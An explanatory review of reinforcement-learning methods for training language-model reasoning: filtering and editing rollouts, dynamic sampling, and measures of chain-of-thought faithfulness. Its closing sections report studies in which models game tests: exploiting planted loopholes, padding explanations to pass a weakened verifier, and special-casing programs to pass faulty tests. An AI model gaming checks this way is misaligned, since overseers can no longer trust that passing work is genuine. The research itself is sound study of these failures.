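Training a model to reason more briefly doesn't always harm accuracy, but its effect on the reasoning is hard to predict. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure. They measured faithfulness by how much a model's chain of thought helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. This measure fell in 11 of 15 settings. On Qwen3-8B, however, one method shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised the measure from 29.8% to 33.1%.

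The losses occurred mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never for anyone else. After one form of length training, it still described raised glucose as the main risk factor, but it answered "yes" for about half of the patients in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

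### Editing the reasoning instead

A filter can only keep or drop a whole rollout. If all eight rollouts contain a good derivation followed by padding, dropping them loses the derivations too, whereas editing them removes the padding and keeps the derivations.

*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, with 4 billion parameters, to edit each correct rollout. This model is instructed to delete repetition, illegible or irrelevant text, and anything after the solution, without rewriting the rest. If the edited version's final answer is still correct, the trainer keeps it and gives it the advantage in the policy update.

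Because the model in training didn't write the edited text itself, the objective also includes a direct preference optimization (DPO) term, which trains the model to favour one version over the other. The paper's main text describes the edited version as the preferred one, but the printed formula favours the original. In the appendix's derivation from the same formula, the update has weight $\alpha$ on the original rollout and $A - \alpha$ on the edited one, where $A$ is the advantage and $\alpha$ is small and positive. On this reading, the ordinary update teaches the shorter text, and the DPO term keeps the model from moving towards it too quickly. This is consistent with an ablation in which removing the DPO term made responses even shorter and reduced accuracy on most benchmarks.

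Averaged over the paper's five mathematics benchmarks, the results with GRPO and with DAPO, which here included a penalty for overlong responses, were:

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | Tokens | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.2 | 3,081 | 43.8 | 963 |
| GRPO with CLORE | 52.3 | 2,460 | 45.7 | 597 |
| DAPO | 53.0 | 2,461 | 33.3 | 605 |
| DAPO with CLORE | 51.3 | 1,966 | 44.0 | 568 |

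With GRPO, CLORE cut the length by 20% for the first model and 38% for the second without lowering average accuracy. With DAPO, the first model's average accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Wu, Xue and colleagues emphasise a combined score for accuracy and length, which can hide such losses. On AIME 2025, for example, adding CLORE to DAPO lowered the first model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.0% but raised its combined score from 1.02 to 1.12.

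CLORE's published edits show the method's appeal and its risk. In one rollout, the editor removed broken code mixed with stray words in several languages, which served no purpose. In another, the model had solved an equation correctly, but its Python check returned "False" because of a rounding error. The model tried to repair the check and then confirmed the answer by hand. The editor deleted all of this checking, which made up 62% of the response. It hadn't changed the answer, but the edited example teaches the model to stop without checking. CLORE edits only correct rollouts, so checks will nearly always look unnecessary in hindsight.

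Yao, Huang and colleagues have the model rewrite its own reasoning in *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (AAAI 2026). For each prompt, the model first writes four rollouts. If any answer is wrong, it writes four more and GRPO proceeds as usual. If all four are right, it rewrites the reasoning to be more organised, coherent and accurate, then answers again from the rewritten version. If these answers are also right, the rewritten rollouts get a reward of 1 and the originals get 0.

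With self-rewriting, the model learns better presentation from groups that would otherwise give no learning signal, and still learns correctness from the harder prompts. When Yao and colleagues instead chose half of the prompts at random for rewriting, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 77.9%.

Training Qwen3-8B with self-rewriting raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.6 points and shortened its responses by 46%, although the rewriting prompt contained no instruction to be brief. Its reasoning quality, as scored by a stronger language model, rose from 72.1 to 79.3 out of 100. Two length penalties raised that score only to 75.0 and left accuracy about the same as before training. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 0.7 points of accuracy with self-rewriting but gained 8.1 points in reasoning quality.

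Self-rewriting also tests its edits more strictly than CLORE does. In CLORE, the final answer is already in the text, so an edit can delete a necessary step and still pass. In self-rewriting, the model has to produce the answer again from the new reasoning. This test is still weak on easy questions, which the model may be able to answer without the reasoning.

Neither kind of editing is designed to supply missing analysis. Deleting the padding from the shallow chain in the bridge example would leave almost nothing. A rewriter could add the missing check of the language, but it is instructed to preserve the original's core ideas. When Yao and colleagues scored rewritten mathematical reasoning directly, the score for avoiding repetition rose by 14.2 points, while the score for avoiding omissions and insufficient depth rose by only 5.3.

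## What does removing rollouts do to the training signal?

A rollout that a filter rejects may still contribute to the update, depending on the training method. Papers use "filtering" for several ways of handling rejected rollouts, and the model learns different things from each.

### Excluding, zeroing and masking

Take a group of eight rollouts with four correct answers, and suppose that a filter rejects two of the correct ones for poor reasoning. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives these advantages:

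| Treatment of the rejected pair | Kept correct (2) | Rejected correct (2) | Incorrect (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Excluded before normalising | +1.41 | none | −0.71 | 0 |
| Reward set to zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Reward set to zero, advantage masked | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 | +1.15 |

Under exclusion, the trainer deletes the pair before it computes the mean and standard deviation. Two of the remaining six rollouts are correct, so the mean is 1/3. The update trains the model to prefer well-reasoned correct answers to wrong ones, but it contains no information about correct answers with poor reasoning. Ye and colleagues' method excludes rollouts this way and also balances right and wrong answers.

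Under zeroing, the pair stays in the group with a reward of 0, and the group's mean reward is 1/4. A correct answer with poor reasoning counts as a failure, so the update directly lowers its probability. But when the filter mistakenly rejects a sound solution, the update makes sound reasoning less likely.

Masking starts from the same zeroed rewards but then sets the advantages of the rejected pair to 0, as the probe-based filter of Parekh and Goyal does. The group's advantages then no longer sum to 0. If the eight rollouts were the only responses the model could write, all equally likely, a small update would change the log-probability of each in proportion to its advantage minus the group's average advantage of 0.14. This difference would be +1.59 for the kept correct rollouts, −0.72 for the incorrect ones and −0.14 for the masked pair. The masked pair would become slightly less likely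 because the kept correct rollouts would take up more of the total probability. In a real model, the pair also shares wording with other rollouts, so its probability could move either way.

The effect also depends on whether the trainer masks the pair before or after computing advantages. If it computes advantages from the original rewards and then masks the pair, the advantages are +1, 0 and −1, and their average is −0.25. In the same simplified setting, the rejected pair would become more likely.

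These differences add up over training. In a simplified example, 25% of a model's responses start out correct and well reasoned, 25% are correct but badly reasoned, and 50% are wrong. The example assumes that the filter never errs, that groups are large, and that each type's share changes at a rate proportional to its advantage minus the average advantage. Without a filter, both kinds of correct response grow until each makes up half of the total. Under exclusion, the badly reasoned ones stay at 25% while the well-reasoned ones rise to 75%. Zeroing removes the badly reasoned ones, and masking does so more slowly. Real responses don't fall into three separate types, but the example shows that exclusion can leave much of the flawed reasoning in place even with a perfect filter.

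### Groups without a gradient

Some filters look only at outcomes, and the simplest discards groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each rollout is correct with probability $p$, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group are correct or all are incorrect is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.5 and 43% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, so discarding it may seem pointless.

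Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DAPO* why removing unanimous groups helps. The trainer averages the update over a batch of prompts, so groups whose answers are all right or all wrong take up places in the batch and make the update smaller and noisier. All-correct groups also become more common as the model improves. The paper's remedy, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing prompts until it fills the batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

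"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" trained Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model than in most of these experiments, and added techniques to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. Since AIME has only 30 problems and the gain depends on the techniques already added, the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would improve plain GRPO.

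The method requires more sampling. If 44% of groups are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math, the trainer has to try about 1.8 prompts for every one it keeps. Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, partly because the model needed fewer updates. A few very long responses also tend to determine how long generation takes, so the extra prompts add proportionally less time.

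Unanimous groups do more harm in algorithms that don't subtract the group mean. Reinforce, the older method that Xiong and colleagues used as their baseline, gives each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, so an all-wrong group makes every answer in it less likely without making a better one more likely. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, removing these groups raised the training reward considerably, while removing all-correct groups helped little. Removing both gave a slightly better reward and kept the model's output more varied. This version, Reinforce-Rej, averaged 28.5% on the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 24.2% for plain Reinforce.

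Xiong and colleagues conclude from these tests that GRPO's success comes mostly from discarding bad groups, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. Subtracting the mean also gives all-wrong groups an advantage of zero, yet Reinforce with the mean subtracted did not earn a higher reward. The tests show that filtering helps Reinforce, but not that it explains GRPO's success.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also raises a theoretical objection to dynamic sampling. It proves that the method enlarges a response's expected advantage by dividing it by the probability that the response's group is kept. If each of $G$ rollouts is correct with probability $p$, a correct response's group is kept with probability $1-p^{G-1}$, because the group is dropped when the other rollouts are all correct too. For an incorrect response, the probability is $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$.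 On a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$ and eight rollouts, the expected advantage of correct responses hardly changes, while that of incorrect ones becomes about 1.92 times as large. The paper argues that the model therefore learns to avoid its observed mistakes and makes too little use of rare successes.

The formulas are right, but the interpretation is questionable. Dynamic sampling does not change the advantages in the groups it keeps, where positive and negative advantages still balance. The average advantage for wrong responses grows in magnitude only because it no longer includes the zeros from all-wrong groups.

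Their remedy, which doubles the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half of the group are correct, may still be useful. On Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it beat GRPO and two variants by about 5% on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiment supports giving correct responses more weight when they are rare, regardless of why this works.

That extra weight is risky for the quality of reasoning, though. Suppose attempts with valid reasoning always pass and those with flawed reasoning pass 5% of the time. If half of the attempts on a prompt are valid, about 5% of the passing answers rest on flawed reasoning, but if only 2% are valid, about 71% do. Checking the reasoning is therefore most important for the rare successes on hard prompts.

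### Choosing rollouts by outcome

A trainer can also sample a large group of rollouts and train on only part of it. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) keep the subset whose rewards vary most, a method they call PODS. They prove that this subset consists of some of the highest-reward rollouts and some of the lowest. If rewards are either 1 or 0, the variance is greatest when half of the subset has each reward, provided the group contains enough of both.

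For example, suppose 8 of 64 rollouts are correct. If the trainer uses the full group, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If it keeps the 8 correct rollouts and only 8 of the wrong ones, the advantages become +1 and −1. Each success has a smaller advantage, but successes now make up half of the rollouts in the update instead of an eighth. Their total advantage, divided by the number of rollouts in the update, therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

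PODS is mainly meant to speed up training. Graphics processors can generate many responses in parallel efficiently, but updating the model on them quickly exhausts the memory. Across six set-ups with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, PODS came within 1% of GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3 times faster than GRPO did. In a comparison of selection rules in one set-up, the highest-variance subset did better than a random one, an evenly spaced one, or one with only the highest rewards.

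The method in *Prune as You Generate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves generation time. After 512 tokens, a small network attached to the model estimates whether each rollout will succeed. The trainer then stops about half of the rollouts, aiming for an even mix of successes and failures among the rest. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3 points on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and training ran up to 1.7 times faster.

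Neither method checks whether the reasoning is sound. If 40 of 64 answers are correct and PODS keeps eight of the correct ones, it may keep a lucky solution over a careful one. A reasoning filter could pick the eight with the soundest reasoning, and this would have little effect on the balance of correct and incorrect answers.

*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) spends extra computation on prompts that ordinary sampling fails to solve. The model first writes five responses per prompt. If all five are wrong, it writes 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random. The trainer discards every wrong answer among these extra responses, which removes over 95% of them, and stores the remaining responses with large advantages to train on again later.

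If one of the 20 rollouts is correct, its advantage is +4.36. The 19 wrong ones would have received −0.23 each, balancing it, but EFRame leaves them out. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards one unusual response without pushing it away from the wrong ones.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on the geometry problems of Geometry3K. Accuracy rose from 38.44% to 50.75% with GRPO and to 55.24% with EFRame, which took 35% longer per step. When they kept the wrong answers from the extra sampling, training accuracy improved faster but test accuracy hardly changed. Even with the wrong answers discarded, the model did worse than with plain GRPO if it did not train repeatedly on stored successes. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the unusual responses, which made the model's output too random when it trained on them only once.

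### Does filtering train on the wrong distribution?

*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by kalomaze, argues against excluding rollouts at all, because a deployed model's responses aren't filtered. If training ignores some kinds of response, it doesn't discourage them, and the model may produce them for users at least as often as before.

kalomaze's post criticises overlong filtering, another technique from *DAPO*. Responses have a maximum length during training, and one that reaches it before giving an answer normally counts as a failure. Yu and colleagues point out that this can penalise sound reasoning for being long, so they tried masking such responses. kalomaze objects that a model can then ramble without penalty, and that hard problems are the most affected because they need long reasoning.

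Counting only finished responses can make a worse model look better. Suppose one model finishes all its responses and gets 50% of them right, while another finishes only 10% and gets 90% of those right. The second model scores higher on finished responses, 90% against 50%, but only 9% of all its responses are correct.

This objection applies most strongly to exclusion, because both the rewards and the mean come only from the kept rollouts. It also applies to masking, which puts no direct pressure on the rejected rollouts but still counts them in the mean. Zeroing avoids the objection because it keeps every rollout in the update and counts the rejected ones as failures. kalomaze recommends treatments of this kind, such as counting cut-off responses as failures or gradually lowering the reward as responses get longer.

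The harm also depends on what the filter rejects. An overlong response usually contains no answer, so ignoring it can hide a failure. When a filter rejects only correct answers with poor reasoning, ignoring them doesn't hide wrong answers, and accuracy needn't suffer. What survives is the flawed reasoning, as in the calculation where exclusion left it at 25%. A filter that can also mask wrong answers, like that of Parekh and Goyal, creates a different problem. In a group with at least one kept success, a padded wrong answer gets an advantage of 0 and a concise wrong answer a negative one, which favours padding on problems the model usually fails. (The sharp fall in flagged responses on LiveCodeBench suggests that other effects were stronger there.)

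*EasyPPO* (2026) tests the objection most directly. It uses proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the model. When the researchers left overlong responses out of the updates to both networks, the reward among finished responses rose. But the share of responses that ran over the length limit approached 100%, and the overall reward stayed low. The critic had learned to predict the reward of a finished response, so its estimates didn't account for the chance that a response would never finish.

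The researchers then trained the critic on all responses and filtered them only from the model's update. Finished responses now tended to score above the critic's estimate, which encouraged the model to finish. This helped, but overlong responses still spiked and reward still dropped. The two set-ups correspond roughly to exclusion and masking, and the result fits the expectation that exclusion is more exposed to these problems.

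An experiment with PODS had the opposite result. Xu, Savani and colleagues compared advantages computed from the selected subset with advantages computed from the full group before selection. Using only the subset, which is exclusion, worked better on Qwen2.5-3B. The results may differ because the rollouts were left out for different reasons. PODS discards surplus examples of a common outcome, and normalising over the full group leaves the update unbalanced. If 48 of 64 answers are correct and the trainer keeps eight of each kind, advantages from the full group are +0.58 for correct answers and −1.73 for incorrect ones. The update would then mostly lower the probability of incorrect answers. Xu, Savani and colleagues acknowledge that their selection changes the distribution of training rollouts, but the selection doesn't single out a behaviour that the model can adopt to escape a penalty.

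Results with overlong filtering in other systems are mixed. Yu and colleagues raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36% by adding it to GRPO. But kalomaze quotes a note in the training software's documentation that most of Yu and colleagues' experiments, including the best one, ran without it. kalomaze also cites Open-R1, a public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's training, in which rewards rose while test scores fell, but admits that there were too many other possible causes to blame the filter.

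*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) helps explain these results. The model's response limit rose from about 8,000 tokens to about 32,000 during training. Overlong filtering improved results at the shorter limit, though an earlier project, Skywork-OR1, had found no clear benefit there. At the longer limit, the model trained without filtering wrote more concisely and scored higher, especially on programming. A likely explanation is that a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, so counting them as failures gives the model a misleading training signal. At a longer limit, more of the overlong responses are rambling and deserve the penalty.

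Applying these results to filters that judge reasoning is an inference, because the experiments tested length limits and selection by reward. Zeroing makes sense when nearly all rejected rollouts are bad. In the audit of the filter by Ye and colleagues, however, about 65% of the correct responses it discarded were sound. Zeroing would mostly penalise good solutions there, so exclusion is safer, even though it puts no direct pressure on flawed reasoning.

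### Hard prompts, saturated prompts and variety

Filtering also changes which prompts the model learns from. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that when rejection sampling draws the same number of responses for every prompt, it keeps more from easy prompts than from hard ones. With eight responses each, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about seven examples on average, and one it solves 10% of the time contributes fewer than one.

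A reasoning filter leaves more groups without a usable success. If it rejects 30% of correct answers, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a usable success falls from 57% to 44% on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time. Without one, exclusion, zeroing and masking all leave the group with no learning signal. A filter that always keeps a minimum number of correct rollouts avoids this, but it may keep flawed ones.

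Trainers often remove the easiest and hardest prompts before training starts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using a collection of problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. They tested a weak model and a strong model 16 times each on every problem. They dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times and problems that the strong model never solved. They also dropped problems on which the weak model did better than the strong one. These often had wrong reference answers. Together with stricter rules for mathematics and science, these filters reduced the collection from 209,600 problems to 91,900.

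Selecting rollouts by difficulty reportedly improved results within a subject but harmed transfer to other subjects. Testing only on the training subject would therefore have missed the harm.

At the other extreme, strong models solve many training problems almost every time. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, argue that the resulting groups of rollouts are correct but too uniform, so the advantages vanish and the model settles into a narrow set of solutions. A zero advantage can't narrow the set by itself, so the narrowing presumably comes from the few groups that still produce an update.

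One method generates some rollouts by choosing with equal probability among a limited set of likely next tokens, instead of using the model's usual probabilities. Mixing these rollouts with ordinary ones makes the groups more varied. On Qwen3 models, this raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 15.1% compared with GRPO.

A reasoning filter could also get a signal from the same groups by setting the rewards of rejected responses to zero. Wen and colleagues found that about 30% of the correct responses to a typical mastered question still contained flaws, according to their judge. Suppose a model answers correctly 98% of the time and a filter rejects 30% of its correct responses. Under the ordinary reward, only 15% of groups of eight contain different rewards. Setting the rejected rewards to zero raises this to 95%. Excluding the rejected responses would add no signal, because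 if the remaining answers in a group are all correct, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero.

A false rejection also does the most damage in these groups. If all eight answers are correct and the filter wrongly rejects one, zeroing its reward gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each. Masking removes the large penalty and keeps the small positive advantages, which may be a reasonable compromise when the filter is only moderately reliable.

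Removing failures can also narrow the model's output. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but the entropy (variety) of its output soon fell. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. When the researchers allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, entropy fell less and later progress improved. Wrong answers therefore seem to help keep the model exploring, even though groups containing only wrong answers were harmful under Reinforce.

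### Reusing failed rollouts

When an instruction has many constraints, training can sometimes use a failed response without counting it as a success. If a model meets each of six constraints 60% of the time, independently, a group of six rollouts has about a 75% chance of containing no response that meets them all. Partial credit for each constraint met gives a denser signal, but two responses with the same score may have met quite different constraints.

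Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, propose changing the instruction to fit the response. Their method, hindsight instruction replay (HiR), works like this:

1. The model writes six responses to an instruction, and a response earns 1 only if it meets every constraint.
2. The trainer selects two failed responses. Early in training it favours those the model was less certain about, and later those that met more of the constraints.
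3. It rewrites the instruction for each selected response by deleting the constraints that the response missed.
4. It trains on the response twice, as a failure at the original instruction and as a success at the rewritten one.

In the running example, a careful two-sentence summary of 52 words would fail because it has to be under 50. HiR would delete the word limit from the instruction and reward the same summary for being two sentences long and avoiding "however". The contrast between the two instructions shows the model which requirement it missed, which a reward for the whole response can't do.

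The selection in the second step uses a measure of uncertainty that, as printed, adds up the entropy of every token instead of averaging it, so a long response can score highly just because it is long. This preference for length should fade, because the weight on the number of constraints met grows by 5% at each training step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

The researchers built a training set of 16,000 instructions with more than five constraints each, and tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on seven instruction-following benchmarks. They report better results than competing methods while using less computation.

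HiR recovers information about constraints, but it wasn't designed to judge reasoning. If the 52-word response came with a chain of thought, the reasoning would refer to a word limit that the rewritten instruction no longer contains. Rewarding that reasoning could teach the model to invent requirements.

Conditional instructions are even harder to handle. HiR treats an instruction as a task followed by a list of constraints, which suits instructions whose requirements must all be met. Suppose an instruction asks for a two-sentence summary if a report is in English, or three main points if it is in French, and bans the word "however" in both cases. The model mistakes an English report for a French one and lists three main points without using "however". If the trainer deletes the unmet requirement for a two-sentence summary and keeps the ban on "however", it may reward a response that followed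 the wrong branch. To reuse this failure properly, the trainer would have to change the condition or supply a French text, then check that the response answers the new prompt.

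## Does the trained model reason better, or only pass the filter?

A model that trains with a filter should learn to pass it more often. It may do this by reasoning better or by writing the kind of text that the filter accepts, and the pass rate can't separate the two. "Reasoning better" can also mean at least four things, each with its own measure:

| Claim | In the bridge example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
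| The reasoning is valid | The text is in English and the draft does have 31 words | A proof checker, or an audit by people or a model |
| The answer depends on it | Had the reasoning named the wrong language, the answer would have been different | Cut or edit the reasoning and sample new answers |
| It is no longer than needed | The model stops once it has checked its draft | Forced answers after each step |
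| The habit carries over | The model also checks conditions in kinds of task it never trained on | The other measures, applied to new tasks |

Whether a model's reasoning is valid and whether its answer depends on that reasoning are separate questions. A model may write a valid analysis and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Or it may mistake an English report for French and translate it, so that the answer depends entirely on a mistake. Parekh and Goyal add that reasoning can entail the answer without having caused the model's internal computation. Editing the text tests whether it influences the answer, but the computation may have other causes that the text doesn't mention.

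Accuracy measures none of the four directly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained models on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and tested them on held-out FOLIO problems. The models became more accurate but did not improve on two measures of whether their reasoning reflected how they reached their answers.

The simplest test of validity is to read a sample by hand. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) did this with 100 correct answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct from each of six benchmarks, and found mistaken reasoning on all six, particularly MathVision. A sample of this size can show that the problem exists, but is far too small to detect a two-point gap like the one Ye and colleagues reported between their filter and plain GRPO.

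### Deleting, cutting and altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) set out the basic tests of whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut the chain short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. Researchers still use these tests, although newer models have superseded the ones in the study.

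Comparing the model's performance with and without its reasoning, as RAIF's filter does, shows whether the reasoning helps, but not which part of it helps.

Altering the reasoning is a more specific test. In the careful chain about the bridge report, a researcher could change "The text is in English" to "The text is in French" and let the model continue. If it translates the report, the answer depended on that sentence. If it still writes a summary, it may not have used the altered reasoning, or it may have corrected the error from the report. Weak dependence on the written reasoning is therefore not always a fault, because a user would want such an error corrected.

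Truncation gives a graded result. The researcher cuts the chain at several points, forces an answer each time, and records how often it matches the answer after the full chain. If $m(f)$ is the share of matches when the model keeps a fraction $f$ of its reasoning, then the area over the curve is

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

Suppose a model's early answer matches its final answer 20%, 30%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the time when it keeps none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area over the curve (AOC) of about 0.43. A model whose answers match 90%, 95%, 95%, 100% and 100% of the time at the same points has an AOC of about 0.04, so its written reasoning hardly affects its answers.

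A value may be low because the question is easy, the model remembers the answer, or it has found a shortcut. Comparing models on the same questions helps to separate these causes, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) did so over the course of reinforcement learning. The researchers planted a loophole in all or part of the data, so that a model could earn the reward without solving the problem. Their TRACE score is high when a model can already earn the reward from a small part of its reasoning. The score rose when a model began to exploit the loophole and stayed flat for a comparison model that did not. On programming tasks, the exploiting model could pass the tests from the very beginning of its chain of thought, while the other model reached a similar pass rate only near the end.

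Like ProFIL's forced answers, this test would reveal little about the bridge summary, which a model can often write immediately. It would reveal more about prompts where the usual shortcut fails.

Other before-and-after studies suggest that a higher reward does not automatically bring dependable reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on five benchmarks and found that faithfulness generally declined during reinforcement learning, even on prompts without misleading captions. The researchers then gave credit only when the answer was correct and a consistent chain of thought supported it, which in the previous section's terms means zeroing the reward of correct answers with poor reasoning. Training collapsed onto shortcuts, and the models did not learn to tell valid reasoning from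 invalid.

The multi-listener study's method, REMUL, rewards a model when other models, the listeners, can follow its reasoning to its answer. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on this reward and a correctness reward together, the two rewards seemed to cancel out and the model learned little.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence on whether a trained habit carries over to new cases. It used gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model than those in most filter experiments. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts how the answer would respond to a change in the prompt, such as a cue that points to a particular option. Training favours reasoning that makes these predictions accurate. The researchers report G-mean, which is high only if the predictions are good both when the cue affects the answer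 and when it doesn't. On kinds of cue absent from training, G-mean reached 81% when they trained on rewritten chains of thought, but levelled off at about 67% with reinforcement learning alone.

Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while the average after rewriting was 133. Longer chains tended to be more faithful before training, and the researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened this correlation. The result is evidence that training transfers from some cues to others within one family of tests. It does not establish whether a model that has learned to check conditions in instructions would also check them in other settings, such as a tool-use task.

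### When the filter is also the judge

If a judge was used as the training filter, its finding no flaws after training doesn't show whether the model reasons better or only avoids the flaws the judge detects. Suppose that before training, 30 of 100 correct answers rest on flawed reasoning and the judge detects 24 of them. After training, it flags none. The number of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning could now be 0 if the model has stopped using flawed reasoning of every kind, about 6 if it has stopped using only the kinds the judge detects, or still 30 if it has replaced each detectable flaw with one the judge misses.

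*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) showed this gap using a task where a program can check the reasoning exactly. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that determine it. Rewarding the reasoning helped when the check was perfect. Training on the exact check for 150 steps raised the score on held-out cases from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training on outcomes alone gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the exact score drifted down to 0.714.

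The researchers also trained on weakened checks. One tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. The model learned to cite too many, and in one late example it listed eight features where three would have been enough. A long enough list is always sufficient, so its explanations kept passing the weakened check. The explanations had an ordinary number of words throughout, so monitoring their length would not have exposed the problem. Of the four kinds of gap that the researchers tried, one did no harm.

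More detailed logging doesn't solve the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a record of everything that happens in training, including each prompt, response, verdict and gradient. If the verifier approves a response, training proceeds identically whether that response is sound or a lucky guess, so the record can't show which it was. The argument assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. An independent check has to supply that additional information.

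A second language model, such as Claude in the audit by Ye and colleagues, provides some independent evidence of better reasoning, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The rising share of prompts that pass the filter in RAIF comes from the filter itself, so it is not independent evidence.

Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that their main metric could be circular. Besides using outside judges, they relabeled LiveCodeBench rollouts by forcing answers again, and tested whether the original probe could still tell padded rollouts from the rest. It separated them perfectly before, during and after training, which is good evidence that the model had not learned to hide padding from the probe. The perfect separation is surprising, though, because on ordinary held-out rollouts for the same task, the probe ranked a padded step above an earlier one only 93% of the time. The test probably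 used clearer cases. The new labels also rely on the same definition of padding.

A stronger check would use a different kind of measurement from the filter's. If a judge selected the rollouts by reading them, evaluators could edit the reasoning and see how the answer changes, if at all. If the filter compared answers, people could read the reasoning. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote which response, and they should see both models' attempts at the same prompts, including the failures. Otherwise a model that has merely stopped attempting hard problems could appear to reason more soundly.

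### Unwanted habits in approved examples

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can pass on a habit it was supposed to remove. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) demonstrated this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The unwanted behaviour was special-casing, in which a program detects a particular test and returns the expected output instead of solving the problem. The experiment had three steps:

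1. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request, told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of its responses.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest solutions, and discarded any hacks that remained. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples.
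3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

The trained model special-cased significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, even though none of the programs it learned from special-cased. The rate fell when the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples.

The model probably learns to game tests from the reasoning in the approved examples. According to ariana_azarbal and colleagues, half of the approved chains of thought mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered a workaround to pass the test, and then wrote the correct program. A filter that checks only the answer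 approves this example, but training on it also teaches the model to consider workarounds that nobody asked for.

Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which text from a model carries statistical traces that can pass on its traits to a copy of the same model, even when the words have nothing to do with those traits. To test for this, the researchers trained other models on the same data. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a great deal to begin with. In every model, though, hacking was more common after training without the system prompt than after training with it. Subliminal learning should be weak or absent between different models, so it can't be the whole explanation.

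The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning, because it has no version that trains on the programs alone. It covers one programming task and a multiple-choice variant, and it uses supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The post reports that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter objected that the comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, which may have taught the model to hack only when told to. The researchers say the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

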